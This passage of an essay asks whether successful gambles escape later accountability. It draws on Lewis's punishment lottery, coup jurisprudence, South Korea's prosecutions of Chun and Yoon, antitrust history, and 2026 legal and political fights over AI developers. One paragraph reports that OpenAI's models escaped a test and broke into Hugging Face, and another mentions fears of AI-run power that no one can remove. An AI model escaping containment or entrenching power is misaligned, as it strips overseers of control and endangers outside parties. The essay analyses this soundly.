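Lewis defended the practice of punishing harmless attempts more lightly. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice, and luck alone determines that one kills and the other misses. Lewis imagines a court that sentences each man to draw lots and punishes him heavily if he loses. The sentences would be equal because both men would face the same risk. The court could match that risk to the one the victim faced, most directly by letting the shot serve as the draw, so that the gunman loses if his victim dies. Courts already do roughly this, so on Lewis's view the two men may be receiving the same punishment, which is exposure to the risk of a heavy penalty.

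Pomona College's *Punishment lottery* records a student's objection that the result is unequal because the loser suffers more than the winner. The teacher replies that people who lose money in an ordinary lottery have no complaint, since they chose to buy a ticket. The teacher adds that Lewis was undecided.

Lewis's lottery is the moral counterpart of the economists' result that punishing only failures can deter enough. A maker whose gamble succeeds has in a sense already served its sentence, which was the risk of punishment. But the lottery is fair only if the losers pay the penalty, which a judgment-proof maker cannot do. The lottery also concerns only fairness between offenders. A maker that loses cannot complain, because it chose to take the risk, but the people it endangered did not choose it.

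### No punishment without an earlier rule

Even if the public agrees that a lucky gamble was wrong and wants to punish the people who took it, there may have been no law against it. Legislators could pass one, but in most constitutional states they could not apply it to past acts. The American constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass *ex post facto* laws, which include laws that make an act criminal after someone has done it. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule, except for acts that were already criminal under the general principles of law recognised by civilised nations.

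People need to know what the law forbids before they act, and without a ban on retroactive punishment a new government could invent crimes to fit its enemies. The ban protects a reckless company for the same reason it protects everybody else. Bostrom makes a similar moral argument when he objects to penalising AI developers for following the incentives society had set.

A later review can punish a lucky gamble only if some rule already forbade the risk. Even the most honest and powerful court would have to acquit a maker whose gamble was legal. The rule need not mention AI. A general ban on reckless endangerment might be enough, though a defendant could argue that it had no warning of how much risk was too much. The need for an existing rule matters much less for the other two kinds of dangerous success, because fraud and armed seizure were crimes long before AI.

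The protection is also one-sided. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, an offender benefits if the state reduces the penalty after the offence, though the United States did not accept that clause. A successful maker that persuades a legislature to soften the law may therefore benefit immediately, while a tougher law would apply only to later makers. Similarly, the United States Supreme Court decided in *Stogner v. California* (2003) that a state could not revive a criminal prosecution after its deadline had passed.

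These limits are strictest for criminal punishment. Legislatures have more freedom to impose retroactive taxes or civil duties. A government could also hold an inquiry or refuse the company new contracts, and voters could vote out the officials involved. A special tax on AI profits might recover much of what the company gained, but it would take as much from a careful company as from a reckless one that got lucky, unless the legislature found a lawful way to distinguish them.

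## Whether earlier winners were ever held to account

A coup leader cannot plead that no earlier law forbade what he did, but some judges have held that his victory changed the law.

### When a coup makes its own law

The theory behind such rulings came from Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal philosopher. He held that each law takes its validity from a higher one, and that the constitution at the top rests on a "basic norm" that lawyers presuppose. If revolutionaries overthrow the constitution and people generally obey the new rulers, lawyers have to presuppose a new basic norm, and the new legal order is valid. If the revolt fails, the old constitution still applies and the same acts are treason. On this view, successful revolutionaries can escape punishment without bribes or threats, because their success makes them the source of the law.

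Pakistan's Supreme Court adopted the theory in State v. Dosso, three weeks after President Iskander Mirza scrapped the constitution and declared martial law. The case concerned men accused of murder who had been found guilty by a council of elders instead of an ordinary court. According to vLex's *Pakistan v Dosso* (1958), the judges decided on 27 October 1958 that a revolution itself creates law, and that courts must test new laws against the new constitution, not the annulled one. Frontline, an Indian magazine, reports that the case came up for hearing on the sixth day after the coup, and that General Ayub Khan removed and exiled Mirza the day after the judgment.

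Judges in several other former colonies relied on the same theory over the next five decades, according to Raza's *On the Disruption of Post-colonial Constitutional Order*. Mahmud's *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason* includes a Ugandan example from 1966.

Pakistan's judges rejected the doctrine in April 1972, in a case about the martial law that General Yahya Khan had imposed three years earlier. A reprint of the law report, *Asma Jilani Case* (2024), records their view that Dosso was "wholly unsustainable" and that the commander of the armed forces had no power to abolish the constitution he had sworn to defend. By then Yahya had lost a war with India and half the country, and he was out of office. The new government kept him under house arrest, but no court tried him.

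The ruling did little to restrain his successors. Pakistan's 1973 constitution defined its overthrow by force as high treason. General Zia-ul-Haq seized power four years later, and within months the Supreme Court excused his coup as a necessity. It did the same for General Pervez Musharraf, who took over in 1999. A special court sentenced Musharraf to death in 2019, but for suspending the constitution in 2007, not for the coup. By then he had been out of office for eleven years and was living in Dubai, where he later died.

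Judges sometimes rule against a government that still has the army behind it. In 2001 Fiji's Court of Appeal held that the constitution the military claimed to have abolished the year before was still in force, and the interim government accepted the judgment and called elections. In April 2009 the same court ruled against Frank Bainimarama, the commander who had seized power in 2006. The next day the president abolished the constitution and dismissed every judge in the country. The outcomes differed because only the first government was willing to obey, and the court could not control that.

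### South Korea's successful coup

South Korea is one of the few countries whose courts have convicted the leaders of a successful coup. The events that led to the coup began in October 1979, when Kim Jae-kyu, the head of the Korean intelligence agency, shot and killed the dictator Park Chung-hee. Soldiers arrested Kim at once, and the state hanged him seven months later.

The general in charge of investigating the murder, Chun Doo-hwan, used his position to seize control of the army on 12 December 1979. In May 1980 he extended martial law to the whole country, and his troops killed about 200 people while suppressing protests in Kwangju. He was president until 1988. Roh Tae-woo, who had joined him in the coup, won the next election and governed until 1993.

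West (1997), in *Martial Lawlessness*, describes how long their protection lasted after that. Chun had made a deal while his friends still held senior commands. He gave up about $20 million, spent nearly two years in a remote Buddhist temple and testified to parliament, apparently believing that this gave him immunity. Kim Young-sam, once an opponent of the generals, merged his party with Roh's in 1990 and succeeded him as president. Many Koreans believed he had promised in return to leave both men alone.

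Prosecutors twice refused to charge the former South Korean presidents Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo. In October 1994 they found that Chun's group had committed mutiny, but said that a trial might divide the nation. In July 1995 they also declined to prosecute over the Kwangju massacre. *The Korean Constitutional Court and Kwangju Massacre* (Lee 2009) reports their reasoning that no court could review the coup because it had succeeded and formed a new constitutional order, an argument close to Kelsen's. The investigators had collected testimony from some 280 people, but they sent the two former presidents written questions instead of interrogating them, out of respect for their "dignity".

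These were officials of an elected civilian government, and the plotters no longer had any formal power over them. But much of the state rested on what the plotters had done, and this can protect winners for years after they leave power. The Constitutional Court let the first refusal stand in January 1995, partly because the accused had helped lay the foundations of the country's political, economic and social order. West points out that calling their regime criminal would cast doubt on laws passed by its irregular bodies, and on judges and officials who had served it.

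Several events then weakened the former presidents' position. Kim Young-sam had quietly retired the last eight generals of Chun's faction from their commands in April 1994, so a trial no longer risked a mutiny. After the second refusal, more than 5,000 university teachers and some 120,000 Catholics joined the call for punishment. In October 1995 an opposition legislator revealed that Roh had hidden a fortune in other people's bank accounts, and Roh admitted collecting about $650 million in office and keeping about $215 million of it. The police jailed him on 16 November. Eight days later Kim, whose own campaign finances were now in question, dropped his policy of leaving the coup to "the judgment of history", and by 3 December Chun was also in custody.

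### One vote short of a time bar

The remaining obstacle was the time limit on prosecution, which under Korean law was fifteen years for the gravest crimes. The Constitutional Court had decided that this period stopped running while a man was president, because the constitution protected him from prosecution in office. But the protection did not cover insurrection or treason. In theory, prosecutors could have charged Chun with either crime during his dictatorship, so the fifteen years had kept running.

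In December 1995 the National Assembly passed two laws. One abolished the time limit for prosecuting insurrection, treason and mutiny in future. The other covered only Chun's coup and its aftermath, and excluded the time up to 24 February 1993 from the limit on the ground that the state had been unable to prosecute until then. It is sensible to exclude the time during which any powerful offender controls the prosecutors.

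Korea's second law nearly failed because of the ban on retroactive punishment. Five of the nine constitutional judges thought it unconstitutional if the fifteen-year limit on prosecution had already run out before it was passed, but striking it down took six votes. Hungary's constitutional court struck down a similar law about the killings of 1956. The result in Korea therefore owed something to the voting rules as well as to the fall of the regime.

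A court convicted Chun and Roh in August 1996, more than sixteen years after the coup, and the Supreme Court confirmed sentences of life for Chun and seventeen years for Roh the following April. Prosecutors charged only sixteen officers. They dropped cases against 22 lower-ranking participants and did not charge 33 others they had investigated over Kwangju. Most of the businessmen accused of paying bribes stayed out of jail before their trials, supposedly to avoid disturbing the economy, and some later received suspended sentences. An AI company might hope for similar leniency because of its economic importance.

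Chun and Roh were both free by Christmas 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *Jailed Ex-Presidents Go Free in South Korea* reports that Kim Young-sam pardoned them with the agreement of his successor, Kim Dae-jung, who had filed a complaint against Chun over the treason charges the junta invented to convict him. As a victim, Kim Dae-jung had more right than most to forgive Chun for himself, but he could not forgive him on behalf of the dead. The pardon left their fines in place, at $270 million for Chun and $350 million for Roh, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kims agree to pardon ex-presidents*. Chun still owed a large part of his when he died in 2021.

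### The coup that failed

On 3 December 2024 another South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got past the soldiers and voted within hours to end martial law. Prosecutors indicted Yoon in January 2025, while he was still formally president, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office that April. In February 2026 a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

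That verdict came after 443 days. Chun's took about 6,100, nearly fourteen times as long.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of success. South Korea was a settled democracy by 2024, its courts had the Chun judgments to rely on, and the 1995 law had removed the time limit for insurrection. Kim Jae-kyu's case is a better match in some ways, since he and Chun faced the same legal system within weeks of each other, and only Kim, who failed to secure power, was hanged. But Kim had killed a president, which no government would have overlooked.

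Yoon could also still resist for a time after he failed. His security service barricaded the presidential residence when investigators first came to arrest him. The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* (2026) notes that he was also charged with ordering the deletion of records from encrypted phones. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that the courts found he had falsified the martial law proclamation and later destroyed it. His resistance delayed the arrest by less than two weeks and led to a separate seven-year sentence, which became final in July 2026.

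The more serious cases against Yoon were still open at the start of December 2026. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reports that the appeal court will rule on his life sentence on 26 January 2027 and that prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. Yoon argues that declaring martial law was not in itself an insurrection and that he only meant to warn the opposition. He is also appealing a thirty-year sentence for sending drones over North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. In November, the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal in a case about testimony under oath, according to UA.News' *Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* (2026), which relays a Korea Herald report.

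### A law rewritten for the telephone companies

Companies that help a government can sometimes get the law changed in their favour without a coup. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American telephone companies helped the National Security Agency collect communications without warrants. The press exposed the programme at the end of 2005, and customers sued AT&T within weeks. Other suits followed, and in 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the AT&T case.

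In July 2008 Congress passed a law telling courts to dismiss such suits if the Attorney General certified, in essence, that the president had authorised the programme and that the government had assured the company in writing that it was lawful. The judge then dismissed the cases, and a federal appeal court upheld the law in December 2011, according to Justia's *Hepting, et al. v. AT&T Corp.* (2011). The United States had joined the case on the companies' side, as the caption of the Ninth Circuit's *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2011) shows. Another group of customers, who argued that the government had in effect confiscated their right to sue, lost the same day because the court had no jurisdiction to hear them, according to FindLaw's *In re NSA Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2011).

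This law has a respectable defence. The companies acted in an emergency on the government's word, and they might have refused to help the next time if courts had ruined them for it. Responsibility arguably belonged with the officials who designed the programme. But suing the government proved just as hard. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency* records that a judge threw out one suit in January 2010 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally. The appeal court revived the suit, but it ended in 2022 without a trial.

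The companies were big firms that the state needed, but they were not exceptionally powerful by the standards of this argument. Their immunity was uncertain for two and a half years, so probably no one counted on it in 2001. But they had the written assurances, which served much the same purpose. A government that wants an AI developer to take a risk could offer it similar letters before the launch.

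### Standard Oil, AT&T and Meta

Dominant firms have usually remained rich and powerful while courts reviewed them, and here the record is less bleak.

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining by around 1880. Most of the methods that Lloyd and others accused it of using were already illegal, but there was no federal law against monopoly until 1890. In 1892 Ohio's highest court ordered the company's Ohio branch to leave the oil trust, and Rockefeller's lawyers eventually regrouped the business under a New Jersey holding company. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting the company into 34 parts.

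Standard Oil was therefore held to account while it was still the largest oil company in the country, though its share of refining had fallen as new oilfields opened. The penalty was a breakup in which shareholders received stock in all the successor companies. That stock soon rose, and Rockefeller became richer than before. Even a large *q* deters nobody if the people who made the decision face almost no penalty.

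The telephone monopoly AT&T is an even better test of whether a state can discipline a supplier it depends on. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to make AT&T give up its equipment factories. Defence officials, who relied on the company for weapons research, wanted the case dropped or delayed, and it ended in a 1956 settlement that let AT&T keep the factories. The department sued again in 1974. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the department to abandon the case because the armed forces needed a single national network. William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, continued it, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies.

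The third level of success, at which the state cannot do without a firm's systems, does not guarantee immunity. AT&T could be broken up without cutting off anyone's telephone, and Baxter had the president's support to proceed. The state's dependence had protected the company a generation earlier, when officials were more willing to give in.

The Meta case is harder to classify, though it looks like an escape from accountability. Facebook, as Meta was then called, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviewed both purchases and allowed them, then sued in December 2020 to undo them. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. He held that the FTC had to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, whether or not it had one earlier, and found that it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed.

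The simplest explanation for Meta's win is that the case against it was weak. Nobody has shown that Meta corrupted the process, and a regulator that approves a deal is in a weak position when it changes its mind eight years later. However, the delay weakened the case further. A court deciding in 2014 would have looked at a market without TikTok. Because the actual ruling depended on the present market, thirteen years of growth and change counted in Meta's favour, although Meta had not needed to obstruct anyone to gain that time. A judge did find in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, but in 2025 he declined to make it sell its browser, partly because AI products had begun to compete with search engines.

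### Who was weak enough to judge

| Winner and decision | Review | Delay | Penalty | What decided the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahya Khan, martial law, 1969 | Supreme Court, 1972 | 3 years | Rule declared illegal, no trial | He had lost a war and his office |
| Chun and Roh, coup, 1979 | Criminal trial, 1996 | 17 years | Long sentences, about two years served | They had left office, lost their generals and met a scandal |
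| Telephone companies, surveillance from 2001 | Lawsuits from 2006 | 5 years | None | Congress changed the law |
| Standard Oil, dominance by about 1880 | Supreme Court, 1911 | 30 years | Break-up, owners kept their shares | New law and a determined government |
| AT&T, monopoly first challenged in 1949 | Settlement, 1982 | 33 years | Break-up, owners kept their shares | Officials overrode the defence department |
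| Meta, purchases in 2012 and 2014 | Trial, 2025 | 11 to 13 years | None | No proof of a present monopoly |

Coup leaders answered to courts only after they had lost power. The state could hold dominant firms to account while they were still rich because it remained much stronger than they were, but it did so late and their owners lost little. These cases fit the weak claim that winners are less likely to be held to account the more they succeed. The strong claim, that success ends accountability altogether, fits only rulers who still control the army.

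Six famous cases are a poor sample, however, because people remember unusual events like the trials of Chun and Yoon more than the generals who died in office. Even if courts had eventually convicted the leaders of twenty of the 200-odd coups that succeeded between 1950 and 2010, only about one in ten successful coups would have ended with its leaders held to account.

The political scientists Hein Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza built Archigos, a database that records how national leaders since 1875 left office and what happened to them afterwards. Leaders removed by force were much more likely to end up in exile, in prison or dead than those who left under the normal rules, so rulers who seize power run serious risks. But the data cover only the first year after a leader's fall, which would miss a trial like Chun's. Being killed by a rival is also different from being held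 to account for one's decisions. Many of these leaders suffered because they had become weak, and they might have suffered just as much if they had governed well.

The cases also leave out people who considered a coup or an illegal merger and decided against it. Nobody can count them, so the threat of punishment could have deterred many people even though the record is full of winners who went unpunished.

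### Could the prospect have deterred them?

Chun had little reason to worry about punishment in December 1979. Park had seized power in 1961 and ruled for eighteen years until he was assassinated. Even if Chun had foreseen everything, he might have accepted about two years in prison in his sixties in exchange for nearly eight years as president. Delay weakens the threat further. Someone who discounts penalties by 5% a year gives a penalty sixteen years away only 44% of its full weight, and one thirty years away about 21%. The earlier calculations ignored this, so they overstated how much later sanctions deter.

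Yoon knew what had happened to Chun, and the 1995 law was public, but neither deterred him. Perhaps he expected to succeed, or believed, as he has said in court, that he was doing nothing illegal. The soldiers he sent to the National Assembly did not fire on anyone, perhaps partly because of memories of Kwangju. If so, the trials of the 1990s influenced the people who had to carry out the orders more than the man who gave them.

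Trials can also make a ruler more reluctant to leave. Newspapers warned during Chun's trial that other Asian dictators might cling to power if retirement led to prison. West thought it conceivable that a dictator who could no longer count on impunity would instead use his power with more restraint. If both effects are real, the threat of trial would discourage some people from seizing power and make those who had seized it harder to remove.

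### How an AI winner might differ

Chun Doo-hwan could eventually be punished because his power depended on other people. Generals reached retirement age, his party needed votes, and a bodyguard talked to prosecutors about the money of his successor, Roh Tae-woo. If an AI winner's security and administration ran on obedient machines, as Forethought fears, a new president could not weaken the winner by retiring loyal officials one by one. Chun also held an office with a fixed term, and he stepped down in 1988 after mass protests had forced a new constitution, whereas a company's founder may keep control for life.

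The cases against Chun also started with complaints from 38 officers, including generals he had arrested, and from 322 citizens, some of them relatives of the dead. If the makers of transformative AI take a gamble and it turns out well, there are no such victims to file complaints.

An AI company that is merely rich and operates in a working democracy is more like AT&T than Chun. This gives some reason for optimism, because a government could sue the company while it was still dominant. But the second AT&T case took more than seven years to settle, which is longer than Anthropic has existed. Breaking up the company, the remedy that worked on AT&T and Standard Oil, may also suit AI badly, because each successor might get a full copy of the dangerous system, whereas an oil company's refineries are divided among its successors.

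## How AI companies have answered for past decisions so far

The history of OpenAI and Anthropic shows what happened when people tried to hold rich AI developers to account while governments were still much stronger than those companies. Both have been rich for only three or four years, so their history cannot show how a court would treat a developer that had dominated an industry for thirty.

### A claim that came too late

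OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave it $38 million in its early years. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and turned it into a public benefit corporation (a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit) in 2025. Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, alleging that they had stolen a charity and enriched themselves. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI to return more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm, and the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring.

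On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took about 90 minutes to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He filed his federal suit in August 2024, so the first claim was too late if he had known about the conduct by August 2021, and the second if he had known by August 2022. The jury found that he had known as early as 2021. Musk said he had understood it only in 2023.

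No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders broke their promise. They might well have won on that question too. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the profit-making arm, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had also reviewed the 2025 restructuring and allowed it with conditions.

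Musk's case against OpenAI is a weak example of a winner escaping through delay, because Musk caused the delay, not OpenAI. He was the richest man in the world, had a rival AI company, and could have sued earlier. A deadline that stops someone in his position from reviving an old grievance is working as intended.

The timing of the deadline matters more, because it ran from when Musk learned of the conduct, long before the conduct became valuable. In 2021 ChatGPT did not exist, and few people would have spent years in court over the legal structure of a research laboratory. By the time $130 billion was at stake, more than 3,000 times what Musk had given, it was too late to sue. Many reckless decisions that succeed will follow the same pattern, because their importance becomes clear only after they succeed. South Korea's parliament justified prosecuting Chun late on the ground that nobody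 had been free to charge him earlier, but Musk was free to sue in 2021.

Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. If he wins there, a court may still have to decide the merits. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) covers a different Ninth Circuit appeal, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. OpenAI has also benefited from procedural rules in another case. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* describes a suit in which anonymous programmers accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code. The appeal judges upheld the dismissal because the programmers had not given enough notice of one of their legal theories.

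### Illinois considers a shield and passes an audit

Companies can also try to change the law before anyone has a claim against them. In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill in Illinois, SB 3444, that would have protected the developers of the largest AI models from liability for "critical harms". A WIRED report reproduced in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026) put the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. Under the bill's text (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), a developer would qualify for protection if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

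Under these thresholds, a careless developer that injured 99 people would have faced ordinary lawsuits, while one that injured 100 could have been immune. The invented firm would probably have lost its immunity because its testers' memo showed that the directors knew of the danger. A firm that had never asked its testers for a figure would have been harder to sue successfully. The bill could therefore have given firms a reason to avoid learning about dangers, although the duty to publish a safety protocol somewhat reduced that incentive.

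The bill also concerned only failures, so it would have weakened the one threat that remains if winners never answer for anything.

There is a reasonable argument for exchanging liability for safety standards, since full liability can deter worthwhile launches. But the exchange makes sense only if the standards are demanding. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill took a markedly weak approach and was unlikely to pass.

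OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that included a liability shield. The bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, considered it a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it might help bring state and national standards together, and that it had said nothing about the shield. Her explanation is hard to accept at face value because the shield is the first thing in the bill's official synopsis. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee, where bills go when they miss a deadline.

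Whatever its reasons, a company that testifies for a bill like this has at least thought about who would pay for a catastrophe. This is modest evidence for the fourth premise, that makers foresee how a later review might go, and it suggests that they take having to pay for failure seriously.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a stronger Illinois bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 6 July 2026). The law covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes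 AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. California's and New York's laws have no such requirement. The original New York bill had an audit clause, but it was removed after the industry objected, according to Transformer.

These duties apply whether or not anything goes wrong, so they would cover a gamble that succeeds. But the penalties are weak. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $3 million in less than half an hour. A bad audit might still hurt a company by frightening its customers or insurers, or by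 giving a future court evidence of what its directors knew.

A law that costs companies so little is easy to endorse. AI also shows signs of the pattern Peltzman described, in which industries shape the rules they failed to stop. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to word state safety laws to exempt some of their main products.

### Fifty states or one Congress

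Illinois law matters less if Congress overrides it. Federal law can displace state law, a power called *pre-emption*, and for more than a year the technology industry has been asking Congress to use it.

*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists federal efforts to override state AI laws, none of which is a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also cut off some broadband money to states whose laws he considered onerous. In 2026 the White House published a framework for a national standard, and the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal policy already displaces some state laws.

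The FRONTIER Act is a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. SB 315 covers the same three subjects. After the November elections, Trahan published an outline under which federal law would displace only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

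Federal pre-emption of state AI laws need not let companies escape accountability. At a debate in December, the industry's representative, Matt Schruers, said that conflicting state rules burden small firms most. One strong national law might also be harder to evade than fifty uneven ones. A Utah legislator, Doug Fiefia, objected to an earlier proposal to suspend state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Pre-emption would appeal to a company that wants to avoid review because the company would have to win over only one legislature and one set of officials.

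The industry did better in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and the legislature replaced it before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the replacement, which relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC, a privacy group, complains that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but the governor had already expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

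### What the political money bought

The AI industry openly spent money on the midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through *super PACs*, committees that may spend unlimited sums on an election if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Both figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

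Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many of them held safe seats and would have won without it. The most prominent candidate it backed in the general election, a Republican senator in South Carolina, lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races where AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money and the result had been called by the morning after the election. The side they backed lost nine of these races, and the groups had spent $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners.

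The industry's best result came earlier, in a New York primary in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost. Other legislators may have concluded that regulating AI could end their careers, which would help the industry far more than the outcome of one race. But Public First had spent $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice as much, so it is hard to attribute his loss to money. The legislators who wrote California's and Colorado's AI laws both won seats in Congress in November.

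The backers may have reached similar conclusions about general elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. By his figures, given in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the two largest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation in September, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

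Stigler's point that voters with too little at stake don't pay attention can explain both the failure and the exceptions. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Data centres use a lot of electricity, and people who live nearby can see them. Very few voters follow the wording of an exemption in a chatbot law, and companies still have an advantage on such details.

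Larger sums did not do much better. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where the party lost nearly every statewide race. Still, $54 million is about twelve hours of OpenAI's revenue, and developers have not yet tried to outspend the public on anything like the scale they could afford.

### Reviews that reached the companies

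The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit by authors. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The law allowed damages of up to $150,000 for each of nearly half a million works, a theoretical maximum above $70 billion that would probably have ruined the company. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files.

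Anthropic was already successful when the case came to court, with working models and rapid growth, but it still paid about a third of that year's revenue. It kept its models, and a year later the same sum was about eight days' revenue. The authors also had advantages that people endangered by a lucky gamble would lack. They could prove that Anthropic had copied their books, and American copyright law sets damages per work, so they did not have to prove how much each copy had cost them. A law that set damages in advance for each unlawful risk would likewise remove the need to prove losses from AI launches, although risks would be much harder to count than books.

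Anthropic also faced a quicker kind of intervention. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) describes how the company launched Mythos 5, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and the federal government suspended it, both in the first half of June 2026. By early July, after the company added safeguards, the government had lifted its export controls on the Mythos and Fable models. The suspension was not a punishment and lasted only weeks, but the government acted against one of the richest AI companies while the danger was still present, and the company had to change its product.

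In July 2026 OpenAI's own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. OpenAI published a report on the incident, and Axios reported that it had also paused part of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also asked California to toughen a safety law it had opposed. Publishing a report satisfies the first of Bovens's conditions, that the actor explains itself. The pause was a penalty, as was Anthropic's later six-week delay in training its next model, but each company chose its own.

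Other lawsuits and investigations were still open in December. Florida has sued OpenAI, and so has the family of a teenager who died of an overdose. The family of a school shooting victim alleges that ChatGPT advised the gunman. A House committee is examining possible conflicts of interest in Altman's investments, and in September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the leading AI laboratories. Senator Ed Markey has predicted that the new Democratic majorities will issue a large number of subpoenas.

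| Episode | What the review concerned | Cost to the company by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI | A success | Defending the case |
| Anthropic's pirated books | A success with identifiable victims | $1.5 billion |
| Suspension of Mythos 5 | A danger that was still open | Weeks of lost access and added safeguards |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | A failure with limited harm | A two-week pause, which OpenAI chose |
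| Lawsuits over deaths | Alleged failures | Legal costs, with no judgment yet |
| FTC and House inquiries | The conduct of successful firms and their leaders | Legal costs, with no penalty yet |

The European Union can also penalise companies that succeed. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that they restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them if they refuse. Basing the cap on the previous year's turnover favours companies that are growing fast. In 2026 the largest such fine on Anthropic would have been about $138 million, less than a day's revenue by the third quarter.

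### Rich companies with rivals

None of these reviews punished a developer for a gamble that harmed nobody. The authors had a claim because Anthropic had taken something from them. Musk had a claim about OpenAI's success only because he had once given it money. Most people endangered by a reckless launch have no such connection to the developer.

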